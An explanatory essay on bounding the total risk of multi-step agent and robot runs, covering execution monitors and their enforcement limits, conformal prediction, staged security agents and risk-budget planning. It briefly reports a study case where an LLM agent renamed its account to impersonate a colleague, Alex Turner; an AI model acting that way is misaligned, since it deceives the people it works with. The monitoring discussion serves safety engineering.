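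The reply is stronger when the prefix casts doubt on the model. The warehouse model predicts about six encounters in 600 decisions. If a run has already had 40, it would be foolish to look up 0.39% in the table. The certifier could have included several candidate laws, each with a prior probability, and the table would then also list their updated weights. This handles the surprises somebody anticipated, but any other surprise is evidence that the original claim was about the wrong object.

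A requirement may also need more memory than any finite automaton has. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gives the example of a variable that must equal the sum of all its earlier values at every step. Similarly, checking that the warehouse robot never delivers more parcels than it has collected requires a running count with no upper limit. With a horizon of 1,000 decisions and at most one parcel per decision, however, the count never exceeds 1,000 and fits into ten bits. In general, any requirement on T steps of a finite-state system needs only finite memory, because a record of the whole prefix is always enough.

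An invariant can still work when memory is unlimited and there is no horizon, as it does in the braking example, where the distance d has no upper limit. However, an exhaustive search of the states may never end. Liveness without a horizon is an exception to the first half of the argument. No finite prefix violates "the robot keeps returning to the charger", so the automaton has no state to mark as *fail*. This is still a claim about a fixed closed loop, but proving it takes something like the falling quantity 2d + v.

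The last reply is that the configuration may not stay fixed. If it changes by a known rule, one can move the changing part into the state. Schneider does this for access rights. His automaton's state contains the current users, the objects and everybody's rights, so granting or removing a right is a step that the policy may allow or forbid. A robot that modifies itself by a fixed rule can be modelled the same way, although its state may become far too large to analyse. If an engineer installs new weights that the model didn't provide for, the bound still holds for the old system, which is no longer in use.

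So the reduction holds as a point of logic, since a claim about a thousand decisions can be as fixed as a claim about one. The two kinds of guarantee differ in what they cover rather than in time. The risk of a shift depends on the building as well as the controller, so any statement that expresses this risk has to include a model of the building. The certifier can insist that the controller stays fixed, but usually can't insist that the building does.

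### What an analysis before the run can decide

An engineer who has stated a requirement on runs still needs to ensure that the system meets it. One way is to analyse every program beforehand and reject those that don't meet the requirement. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, limits such analysis. If some programs compute a function with a given property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the function it computes has that property.

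Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, use the halting problem to argue for a similar limit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it ever stops. The paper's example is the policy that a program never writes to the boot sector, the part of a disk that starts the computer. Suppose a checker could decide for every program whether it obeys this policy. Given any program M, one could build a new program that simulates M without touching the disk, then writes to the boot sector if the simulation ends. The new program violates the policy exactly when M stops, so the checker could be used to tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

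Hamlen and colleagues define static analysis as a procedure that always reaches a verdict in finite time before the program runs, so the policies it can enforce exactly are the decidable ones. "The program terminates within 100 steps" is decidable because a program can read at most 100 input symbols in that time, and the checker can simulate it on every input of that length. Without that limit, "the program eventually terminates" is undecidable. A horizon can therefore make an undecidable question decidable, but answering it may still be impractical, since there are about 10³⁰ sequences of 100 binary symbols.

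These limits apply to methods that have to work for every program. People can still prove a particular program correct, as with the braking robot, and the limits don't apply to systems with finitely many states, where an exhaustive search eventually ends. An analysis can also avoid the problem by rejecting some acceptable programs. Hamlen and colleagues mention one that enforces "eventually terminates" by accepting only programs that stop within 100 steps. The developer can also supply a proof with the program, which a simple checker verifies before anyone runs it. Schneider describes this approach, called "proof-carrying code".

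### What a monitor can enforce

An execution monitor watches the program as it runs and intervenes before a forbidden step. For example, it can stop a program that is about to write to the boot sector, without having to predict in advance whether the program will ever do so. Schneider considers monitors that see only the steps of the current run and can halt the program. He derives three conditions on the policies they can enforce.

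- The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it to other runs.
- If the policy forbids a prefix, it also forbids every continuation of that prefix. The monitor can't let a bad prefix pass in the hope that later steps will redeem it, because the program might stop first.
- If the policy forbids a run, it already forbids some finite prefix of it.

Only safety properties satisfy all three. A monitor can therefore enforce "send no messages after reading a file" but not "every customer who pays receives the service". After a customer pays, the monitor can block every action by the seller except providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

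However, a monitor can't enforce every safety property by halting the program. Schneider compares two limits on how long a user may have to wait for a resource. If the limit is a number of execution steps, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before the limit passes. If it is a number of seconds, halting the program doesn't help, since time goes on. The same difficulty affects a robot that has to move away from a fire exit within ten seconds, because stopping it there would keep the exit blocked.

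Hamlen and colleagues generalise this point, arguing that Schneider's conditions give only an upper limit on what monitors can enforce, even with the further condition that the monitor can compute its verdict on every prefix. A monitor also needs a response that the policy permits, so one that can only terminate programs can't enforce a policy against termination. It must also detect the problem early enough to prevent a violation. In one of their examples, a program signals that it has finished with a resource, and a service then gives the resource to another program. If the first program uses it again, the monitor can detect the violation, but by then two programs may be using the resource at once. To prevent this, the monitor would have had to determine at the time of the signal whether the program would ever use the resource again, which is undecidable in general.

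Schneider notes that, in practice, the monitor must also see every relevant step, and the program must not be able to tamper with it. For the rule about messages, somebody has to identify every way the program can send one, including obscure ones. Otherwise, messages can get out even though the monitor enforces the formula correctly.

In Hamlen and colleagues' model, a monitor can read the program's code, so it can enforce every policy that static analysis can by running the analysis as soon as the program loads. They still see reasons to prefer analysis beforehand, because it doesn't slow the program down and it finds problems before the program runs, whereas a monitor may have to undo a partly completed operation.

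### What rewriting adds

A third method rewrites the program before it runs. Hamlen and colleagues require that the new program always satisfy the policy, and that it behave equivalently to the old program if the old one already satisfied the policy. A rewriter can replace a monitor by inserting the monitor's checks into the program.

A rewriter can also enforce policies that a monitor can't. Suppose a directory contains a secret file, and the policy is that a program must behave exactly as it would if the file weren't there. This policy compares two possible runs, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program complies. A rewriter can enforce it without deciding that, by changing the program so that every directory listing leaves out the secret file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it.

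Rewriting has limits too. If two programs count as equivalent when they halt on the same inputs, no rewriter can enforce the policy "the program halts on at least one input". Hamlen and colleagues show that such a rewriter could be used to decide which programs satisfy the policy, which no algorithm can do.

None of these results gives a monitor a direct way to enforce the 1% limit on collisions per shift, because no single shift violates it. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter safety property that implies the limit. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent information leaks likewise enforce a stronger policy that rules out leaks. In the warehouse, the monitor could halt the robot whenever anybody is within two metres. If a halted robot can't hit anyone, the risk in the three-state model falls to zero. But the robot would also stop for the 999 in every 1,000 encounters that would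 have ended without a collision.

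## From the error of one step to the risk of a run

The three-state model of the warehouse gives the risk of a shift directly, but engineers often lack such a model and may only have evidence about single decisions. For example, a tester might replay recorded scanner readings and find that the controller gives a wrong output once in a thousand decisions. But the requirement applies to a shift of 1,000 decisions.

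### The union bound and the product formula

Let pₖ be the probability that step k of a run fails, and T the number of steps. The average number of failures per run is p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T, because averages add up whether or not the steps influence each other. Every run with a failure contributes at least 1 to the count, so the share of runs with a failure can't exceed this average. This gives the *union bound*, also known as Boole's inequality:

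Pr(at least one failure) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T.

A certifier who wants a risk of at most 1% over 1,000 steps can limit the risk of each step to 0.001%, without knowing how the steps depend on each other. The limits don't have to be equal, as long as they add up to at most 1%, and an agent can also divide this total among the steps through the actions it chooses.

The other route is to multiply. Let λₖ be the probability that step k fails given that all earlier steps succeeded. A run without failures has to get through step 1, then through step 2 given that it got through step 1, and so on:

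Pr(no failure) = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_T).

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is exact no matter how the steps depend on each other. If the certifier shows that λₖ ≤ αₖ at every step, the risk of the run is at most 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_T).

When the total is small, the two bounds are nearly the same. With a bound of 0.00001 per step over 1,000 steps, adding gives 1% and multiplying gives 0.995%. With 0.001 per step, adding gives 100%, which is no bound, and multiplying gives 63%. But a bound on either pₖ or λₖ isn't a bound on the other, because pₖ is an average over all runs, including those that have already gone wrong, while λₖ covers only the runs that have been clean so far.

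A correct per-step bound can also be very loose. In the warehouse chain, the probability of a collision at the next decision is 0 in *clear* and 0.001 in *near*, so 0.001 is a valid bound in every state, whatever happened before. Multiplying over a shift gives a bound of 63% on the risk of a collision. The actual risk is 0.98%, because somebody is near the robot at only about 1% of decisions, which the per-step bound doesn't account for.

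### Equal step risks, different run risks

Suppose the tester knows only that each decision is wrong with probability 0.001, averaged over all shifts. If the 1,000 decisions in a shift are independent, about 63% of shifts contain an error, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. Without independence, the share can be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. Two hypothetical faults produce these extremes.

- In one shift out of a thousand, somebody mounts the scanner upside down, and every decision in that shift is wrong. All other shifts are free of errors. The risk of a shift is 0.1%.
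- A timer in the controller restarts every 1,000 decisions, and the controller gives a wrong output at each restart. The timer's position at the start of the shift is random. Each decision is wrong with probability 0.001, but every shift contains exactly one error, so the risk is 100%.

The risk can't be below 0.1%, because a run is at least as risky as any one of its steps. A fleet in which some robots have the scanner fault and the rest have the timer fault can have any risk in between. Testing single decisions drawn at random from many shifts will give the same error rate for all of these fleets.

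The conditional probabilities do differ between the two faults. With the timer fault, the probability of an error at decision k, given no earlier error, is 1/(1001 − k). It begins at 0.001, reaches 0.002 at decision 501 and is 1 at decision 1,000. With the scanner fault, it drops to 0 after the first decision. So a certifier who puts 0.001 into the product formula at every step gets a valid bound for the scanner fault but not for the timer fault.

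An agent's confidence at each step also doesn't determine how likely the whole run is to succeed. Lin and colleagues describe an agent with two steps whose success depends on one toss of a fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads, the run succeeds half the time. If step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails, the run never succeeds. Either way, an agent that states 50% confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated, meaning that it is right as often as it claims. Multiplying the two confidences gives the run a 25% chance of success, which is wrong in both cases.

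One could avoid this by counting a step as successful only if the run can still succeed afterwards. In the case where the run never succeeds, step 1 would then always count as a failure. But as Lin and colleagues note, nobody can observe this kind of success during the run. Estimating it is as hard as estimating the risk of the run.

There is little data on how strongly the steps of real agents depend on each other. Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent acts through text commands. For both models they tested, a step was more likely to succeed if all earlier steps had succeeded. Beyond the first few steps, more runs had no failed step than the product of the average success rates predicted. In chains of questions, only one of four conditions showed such an effect, and only barely. For the household agents, as with the scanner fault, assuming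 independence is therefore too pessimistic. The calculation also assumes that one failed step ruins the run, which is false for agents that notice a mistake and try again.

Failures cluster partly because later steps build on an early mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In another run the paper describes, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The 95 runs can't show how often steps fail, since all of them were failures. The analysis also relied on a language model to annotate the runs.

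### Long horizons

If the conditional failure probability is the same p > 0 at every step, a run survives T steps with probability (1 − p)ᵀ, which approaches 0 as T grows. With p = 0.001, the probability of survival falls below one half after 693 steps and is about 0.005% after 10,000. Failure is certain in the long run even if the conditional failure probability varies, as long as it never drops below some fixed positive number. This does not affect the proof for the braking robot, because an invariant makes the risk of every step exactly zero.

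*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by Toby Ord, applies the constant-rate model to AI agents and measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human. Under this model, doubling the length squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. Ord considered the evidence only suggestive, and he and others later concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

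Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual data can't support this conclusion, because a mix of tasks with different constant failure rates also produces a falling average rate. Suppose half the tasks have a failure probability of 10% per step and the other half 1%. The average is 5.5% at the first step. After 20 steps, the average among surviving runs is 2.2% because most of them are on the easier tasks, although no task has become safer.

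Running each task several times helps separate the two explanations. If tasks differ a lot in difficulty, two runs of the same task will usually both succeed or both fail. Zhao applied this idea to public data from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. For five leading models in an older release of the data, the results were evidence against a failure rate that is constant or falling on average. They rest on assumptions that the data can't verify, and in a newer release the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. A failure rate measured on short runs may therefore not carry over to long ones, and using it could overestimate or underestimate their risk.

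An unlimited horizon is manageable if the step risks shrink fast enough. Suppose the total may be at most δ, and step k gets the limit δ/(k(k + 1)). Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), almost everything cancels when the limits are added up:

δ(1 − 1/2) + δ(1/2 − 1/3) + … + δ(1/T − 1/(T + 1)) = δ(1 − 1/(T + 1)).

This is below δ for every T, so by the union bound the risk of a run of any length is at most δ. With δ = 1%, the allowed failure probability is 0.5% at the first step, 0.009% at the tenth, and about one in a hundred million at the thousandth. The limit at the thousandth step is a thousand times stricter than if δ were divided equally over 1,000 steps.

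The limits need a finite sum, and it isn't enough for them to approach zero. If the conditional failure probability at step k is 1/(k + 1), the probability of surviving T steps is 1/2 · 2/3 · … · T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1), so failure is still certain in the long run.

A shrinking schedule is seldom realistic for physical failures, because a robot's brakes don't get safer with every decision. It works better when each step is a test and more data can make the test more reliable. Suppose engineers keep releasing new versions of the controller and want to reject any whose risk is above 1% per shift. If each test wrongly passes a bad version 5% of the time, one will eventually pass if bad versions keep coming. A system that keeps proposing changes until one passes creates the same problem. Under the schedule with δ = 1%, the first version must complete 528 independent test shifts without a collision,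 and the thousandth must complete 1,833. The probability that any bad version ever passes then stays below 1%. The thousandth test needs only about three and a half times as many shifts as the first, even though its allowed probability of wrongly passing a bad version is about 500,000 times smaller.

### Split conformal prediction

*Split conformal prediction* is one way to get a per-step guarantee without a model of the environment. It turns a trained model's answer into a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. The procedure has four steps.

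1. Set aside n cases with known answers that played no part in the training.
2. Give each case a score that measures how badly the true answer fits the model's output. For example, use 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new case, output every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

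With 99 cases and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. The proof, which *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives, assumes only that the 99 old cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so with probability 95% it is among the lowest 95 and the set contains the true answer. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that this holds even if the model is extremely poor. A poor model produces larger sets, which are less useful.

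The guarantee holds on average over cases, so the set might contain the true answer 99% of the time for easy cases and far less often for hard ones. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) contrasts this average guarantee with one for each individual input, which generally isn't possible without further assumptions when the answer is a number on a continuous scale. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that is too low. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains how split conformal methods can also give a guarantee that holds, with high probability, for the sample drawn.

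This matters for runs because the cases in which step 1 succeeded are a selected group. A 95% guarantee for step 2 holds on average over all cases and may fail within that group. Conformal guarantees are therefore enough for the union bound but not for the product formula.

Long runs also need a lot of data. To keep the total at 1% over 1,000 steps, each step needs α = 0.00001. With fewer than 99,999 calibration cases, the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, and the only safe output is the set of all possible answers. An agent's actions also influence its later inputs, so these inputs may not be exchangeable with the calibration data. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) shows that the guarantee still holds under suitable conditions, with a small, stated loss.

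Calibrating all the stages of a run together, when possible, avoids the problem of dependence. Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, takes the worst score from each calibration run and computes one threshold from these scores. Every stage of a new run scores below the threshold exactly when the run's worst score is below it. Because the whole run is the unit of calibration, it does not matter how the stages depend on each other.

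Kotte tested this on a program that finds names in news articles, links them to a knowledge base and classifies them. The target was for all three stages to be right in 90% of cases. The method reached 96.4%, compared with 93.4% for the union bound and 86.5% when each stage had its own 90% guarantee. But with a target of 80%, it reached only 76.6%, while the union bound reached 88.7%.

### A staged security agent

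Joint calibration needs scores from every stage on the same runs, which may not be available when the stages come from different suppliers. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, by Zhenpeng Li, studies what can still be certified without them. Its composition theorem contains both the union bound and the product formula. Li relies on the union bound because the stages have only conformal guarantees.

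The union bound counts a run twice if two of its stages fail, so a natural improvement is to subtract the overlap. For two stages, this gives the exact risk, p₁ + p₂ − q₁₂, where q₁₂ is the probability that both fail. For three stages, knowing the overlap of every pair is not enough to determine the risk. Li constructs two pipelines with the following probabilities for the number of stages that fail.

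| Failed stages | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 4% |
| One | 0% | 69% |
| Two | 69% | 0% |
| Three | 4% | 27% |

In both pipelines A and B, each of the three stages fails with probability 50%, and each pair of stages fails together with probability 27%. But at least one stage fails in 73% of runs of pipeline A and 96% of runs of pipeline B. If the stages failed independently, at least one would fail in 87.5% of runs.

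Subtracting all three overlaps from the sum gives 150% − 81% = 69%, which is too low for both pipelines. Subtracting only two of them can't give too low a figure, because stage 2 adds only the failures that stage 1 hasn't caused, and stage 3 adds at most those that stage 2 hasn't caused. This gives 150% − 54% = 96%, the exact risk of pipeline B. Li uses the same idea for any number of stages, subtracting one overlap for each stage after the first.

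The experiments used only two stages, so nobody has tested the results for three or more on a real agent. The first stage sorted network traffic into five categories, such as normal traffic or an attempt to overload a server. The second identified the variant of the attack. Li tested six open language models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on two datasets, each with attacks from a single category. Each stage's set of answers had a 95% guarantee of containing the true one, so by the union bound both sets should be correct in at least 90% of runs. The average was 92.7%, and the lowest of the 12 combinations of model and dataset was 89.4%. Since the guarantee is an average over calibration samples, one result slightly below the target doesn't contradict it.

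Li then tried to certify a failure risk below the union bound's 10%. Separate audits of the two stages and their overlap lowered the average bound only to about 9.9%, while counting failed runs directly lowered it to 8.6%. These audits used 3,500 runs for one dataset and 1,376 for the other. With only 397 and 109 runs, the direct count gave 12.4%, worse than the union bound. An audit can be used to prove that the stages fail together only if it is large enough to contain some joint failures. Even with the larger audits, five of the 12 combinations did not get a bound below 10%.

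The correlation between the two stages' failures was close to zero on one dataset and averaged 0.58 on the other. The correlation stayed about the same when different models handled the two stages, which suggests that some cases are hard for every model. In an earlier version of the experiment, the average correlation was 0.78, but only because the second stage's labels were the first stage's labels under new names.

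Finally, Li calibrated the first stage on one dataset and used it on the other. In all 12 combinations of model and direction, the set didn't contain the true category for any of the 2,000 test cases. Two of the models still ranked the true category first in 77% or 78% of cases in one direction. The models had given their answers probabilities close to 100% on familiar traffic, so the thresholds were very strict. In one combination, a category needed a probability of 98.8% to enter the set, but the true category never got more than 86.6% on the new traffic.

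Li couldn't repeat this test for the second stage, because the two datasets contain different attack variants. But a run is at least as risky as its worst step, so a first stage that always fails makes the risk of the run 100%. The failure was easy to notice without knowing the true answers, because at least 96% of the sets in every combination were empty.

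## Choosing actions under a limit on total risk

Li's audits take the agent's behaviour as given and measure how often its runs fail. The agent or its planner can also use a limit on the risk of a run to choose that behaviour, by looking for the policy that is fastest or uses the fewest resources while staying within the limit.

### Chance constraints and average costs

A *joint chance constraint* states such a limit. If Cₖ stands for the requirement at step k, for example "the robot touches nobody", the constraint is

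Pr(C₁ and C₂ and … and C_T) ≥ 1 − Δ.

The probability of any failure in the run is then at most Δ. The constraint is "joint" because one limit covers all the steps. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a planner that accepts tasks with limits of this kind. In its main example, a passenger in a small automated aircraft wants to fly from Provincetown to Bedford, Massachusetts, and spend five to ten minutes over a scenic area on the way. The probability of missing these goals may be up to 1%, but the probability of entering a no-fly zone or a storm may be at most 0.0001%. So one flight can have several risk budgets, and each requirement counts towards exactly one.

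Many planners instead add a large penalty for failure to the quantity they are minimising, such as travel time, and choose the plan with the lowest average total. Suppose the warehouse robot can take a shortcut with a 2% risk of collision or a longer route with a 0.1% risk, and a collision counts as 1,000 lost minutes. The penalty adds an average of 20 minutes to the shortcut and 1 minute to the longer route. The robot will take the longer route if it is 10 minutes slower, but the shortcut if the longer route is 30 minutes slower. A 1% limit on the risk of collision rules out the shortcut in both cases.

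Another approach, the *constrained Markov decision process*, limits the average total of some cost. Ono and colleagues object that this can't guarantee a bound on the probability of failure. Their objection holds for costs like repair bills. An average bill of €5 per shift can come from €100 of damage in 5% of shifts or from €5,000 of damage in 0.1% of them. A €5 limit on the average allows both cases, while a 1% limit on the probability of damage allows only the second.

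However, the objection overstates the problem when every failure has a cost of exactly 1. In that case, a limit on the average number of failures also limits the risk, as in the union bound. If the run ends at the first failure, as the robot's shift does, the average number of failures equals the risk. Unlike a limit on average cost, a chance constraint also doesn't account for how bad a failure is.

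### Dividing the risk among the steps

Checking a joint chance constraint directly requires computing the probability that an uncertain path stays clear of every obstacle at every step, which has no simple formula. Ono and colleagues instead use an approximation called *risk allocation*.

1. Divide Δ into shares δ₁, δ₂, …, δ_N, one for each requirement, that add up to at most Δ. By the union bound, the risk of the run is at most Δ if each requirement i fails with probability at most δᵢ.
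2. Turn each share into a safety margin. Suppose the robot's deviation from its planned path follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the planned path stays at least σ · z(δ) away from a wall, the robot hits the wall with probability at most δ. Here z(δ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ.
3. Search for the path and the shares together, so that the whole plan costs as little as possible.

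Dividing the allowed risk equally across a run is usually wasteful. Ono and colleagues give the example of a racing driver who accepts a 0.1% risk of crashing during a race. A good driver takes more of that risk at the corner, where a narrow safety margin shortens the path, and less on the straight, where a wide margin barely lengthens it.

Suppose the warehouse robot has to turn a corner and then pass a shelf, with a total risk limit of 1% to divide between the two and σ = 10 cm at both. In this invented example, each centimetre of margin lengthens the route by 1 cm at the corner but only 0.1 cm at the shelf.

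| Share for corner | Share for shelf | Margin at corner | Margin at shelf | Added to route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 25.8 cm | 25.8 cm | 28.3 cm |
| 0.9% | 0.1% | 23.7 cm | 30.9 cm | 26.7 cm |
| 0.99% | 0.01% | 23.3 cm | 37.2 cm | 27.0 cm |

The best division gives the corner about 0.93%, but it is barely better than the one in the middle row. At the best division, a little extra risk would shorten the route equally in either place, so moving risk from one to the other would not make the route shorter.

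Real plans have many more requirements. Ono and colleagues prove that the search is a convex optimisation problem if the allowed region has no obstacles to go around and Δ is at most 50%. Standard methods solve such problems efficiently. An obstacle makes the search harder because the path has to pass on one side or the other. Their planner searches through the combinations of sides and assigns the obstacle's share of the risk to whichever side it picks.

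Wind and other disturbances also add up, so σ would grow throughout the flight without course corrections. Automatic steering keeps σ down, but a large deviation may require a stronger correction than the motors can deliver. The planner reserves part of the risk budget for that event.

The union bound wastes most of the budget if the failures always occur together, as with the upside-down scanner. Ono and colleagues argue that it wastes little in most practical problems, because hitting an obstacle at one step doesn't usually imply hitting one at another. This argument seems less convincing when the steps are very short, since a robot that has drifted too close to a wall will probably still be too close a tenth of a second later.

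The assumption of a normal distribution is a bigger concern. A limit of 0.0001% on a single requirement corresponds to a margin of about 4.75σ, and few engineers have enough data to know how often deviations that large occur. If they are more common than the normal distribution predicts, the plan exceeds the risk limit in flight despite satisfying it in the model.

### Keeping the remaining budget in the state

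In the example of the corner and the shelf, the planner fixes the shares before the run. An agent that reacts to events also has to track how much of its risk budget is left. Suppose the robot has two identical crossings ahead, and can take each one slowly without risk or fast with a 0.8% risk of collision. With a limit of 1%, it can take one of them fast but not both, because two fast crossings carry a 1.59% risk. A fixed rule that uses only the scanner readings would have to treat the crossings alike, because the readings are the same at both.

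The remedy is to add the remaining budget b to the state, just as an automaton's memory can be added to check a requirement on a whole run. The run starts with b = Δ. In state s with budget b, the agent may choose an action a only if it can assign a budget b(s′) to every possible next state s′ so that

r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s′) ≤ b.

r(s, a) is the probability that the action immediately causes a failure, and the sum covers the next states without a failure. After a fast first crossing, 0.8% + 99.2% · b(s′) can be at most 1%, so the robot has about 0.2% of risk left, which is too little for another fast crossing.

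This rule keeps the risk of the run within Δ. With no steps left, the remaining risk is zero, so it is within any budget. If the risk from every state is within its budget with k − 1 steps left, the same is true with k steps left, because the risk is then r(s, a) plus the average risk of the next states, which the inequality limits to b. The starting budget is Δ, so repeating this argument back to the start gives the bound.

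The agent also must not assign a state less risk budget than the safest policy from that state needs. In the three-state warehouse chain, a robot that always slows down near people has a 0.98% risk per shift. A 1% limit therefore leaves only 0.02% for the times it carries on instead of slowing down.

A simpler method subtracts the risk of each action from the budget and carries the rest forward, whatever happens next. This also satisfies the inequality, but it can be very restrictive. Each time the warehouse robot slows down for a person, it adds 0.1% risk, so ten encounters would use up its 1% budget. Roughly two shifts in five have more than ten encounters, and in those the robot would have to stop work early. The general rule avoids this by assigning more budget to shifts that turn out busy and less to quiet ones, so that the average stays within 1%.

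Both methods rely on the environment model for the probabilities. Storing the budget also enlarges the state, although the agent can round the budget down to one of a limited number of values, which only makes it more cautious. Some shields track the remaining budget in this way and block actions whose risk exceeds it.

### Limits on single acts and limits on courses of action

Limiting the risk of each act separately would avoid the bookkeeping, but it doesn't limit the total risk. For example, a limit of 5% per act allows two independent acts with a 4% risk each, and their combined risk is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%. It also allows a hundred such acts, with a combined risk of about 98%.

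*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raises the same problem for moral theories that forbid certain acts absolutely, such as killing an innocent person. These theories need a rule for acts that might be of the forbidden kind. The prohibition would rule out almost everything if any chance were enough to make an act wrong, but would almost never apply if certainty were required. The obvious compromise is a threshold, for example that the chance of killing an innocent person must be below 5%.

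In their counterexample, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier. The moral theory allows, and even requires, killing somebody who is deliberately attacking others, but it absolutely forbids killing somebody who endangers them unknowingly. Suppose each skier has an independent 4% chance of being unaware of the danger. The theory then permits shooting either one, but shooting both carries a 7.84% risk of killing an innocent person, so the theory forbids shooting both even though it permits each shooting on its own.

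One could reply that each shot should be judged separately, so both are permitted, but then whether the shooter may act would depend on the number of bullets, which is hard to believe. Jackson and Smith suppose that the shooter can hit both skiers with a single bullet. That is one act with a risk of 7.84%, so it would be forbidden, even though firing two bullets would be allowed.

In *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend the threshold by applying it separately to each person who might be wronged. They base this on what an individual is entitled to object to. Each skier faces a 4% chance of being wrongly killed, so the shooter may fire at both, with one bullet or two.

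In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) points out that the original problem returns when several acts endanger the same person. He also shows that a limit per person can favour the worse of two options. Suppose the limit is 10% and a soldier can end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The limit rules out the shooting but allows the destruction of a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk.

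Another reply applies the threshold to sequences of acts, so that taking one 4% risk makes a second impermissible. Huemer tests this rule on criminal trials. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold, millions of convictions will almost certainly include somebody innocent, so the rule would forbid any large justice system. The rule also leaves unclear whose acts count. If all convictions count, each trial makes the next one harder to decide. If only a jury's own convictions count, a jury that has already convicted somebody with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty of guilt for its next conviction, while a new jury needs 95%.

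Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, prefers to apply the threshold only to single choices. On this view, the shooter with one bullet still makes two choices, one about each skier, and carries them out with one movement. But if the shooter can only hit both skiers or neither, there is just one choice, and it exceeds the threshold. Tarsney admits it is awkward that shooting both with one bullet is then permitted only if the shooter could also have shot them separately. The view also permits one person to take a thousand independent 1% risks of killing somebody innocent, although the chance that nobody innocent dies is about 0.004%. Tarsney thinks it would be even less plausible to forbid an act because the agent had already used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget" than somebody else.

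One can also drop the threshold and weigh the risk against the benefit. Huemer suggests multiplying the weight of the reason against a wrong by the probability of committing it. Two acts that are each worthwhile are then normally worthwhile together, but enough benefit can justify any risk, so the prohibition is no longer absolute. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) argues that orthodox expected utility theory can preserve absolute prohibitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the idea with a scale on which saving lives is worth at most 100 in total and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Saving any number of lives then cannot justify a certain killing, but saving enough of them can justify a risk of up to 10%. An act with a 9% risk of killing counts as −90 on this scale, so two such acts count as −180, which no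 number of saved lives can outweigh. Either act could be justified alone, but not both together, which is close to a limit on sequences.

For an engineered agent, a joint chance constraint is a limit on a sequence of acts. Tarsney's objection to a personal risk budget has less force here, because the designer deliberately gives the robot one. Huemer's questions still apply, because somebody has to decide whether the budget covers a shift or a year, and one robot or the whole fleet. A joint limit also allows almost all of the 1% to fall on one worker whose desk is beside the robot's usual route, so the designer may need a limit per person as well.

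### Applying the limit again during the run

Even if everyone agrees on the budget and the horizon, the limit can permit a plan at the start of a run and forbid the same plan partway through. Suppose the robot may fail a delivery with probability at most 10%, and it has two routes. The long one takes 25 minutes and has no risk. The short one takes 10 minutes, but there is a 10% chance that crates block the way. The robot can then squeeze past, which adds no time but fails with probability 90%, or back out, which brings the whole trip to 200 minutes.

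The plan "take the short route and squeeze past if necessary" has a risk of 10% · 90% = 9%, so it meets the 10% limit at the start. If the robot finds the crates and then applies the same limit to the rest of the trip, it may not squeeze past and has to back out. A robot that works this way needs 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 200 = 29 minutes on average, so the long route would have been better.

Renewing the limit can also allow too much risk. Suppose an agent gets ten successive chances to take a gamble with a 9% chance of failure. It can take the first and plan to decline the rest, which meets a 10% limit. If the limit then resets to 10%, it can take the second gamble by the same reasoning, and so on. After all ten gambles, the probability of at least one failure is 61%, even though each plan met the limit when the agent made it.

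One solution is to use the budget in the state to enforce the limit set at the start. Since crates block the way in only 10% of runs, the robot can allow up to 100% risk in that situation without exceeding 10% overall, so the 90% gamble is within budget. The robot gets the full benefit of its plan, and the original bound on the run still holds.

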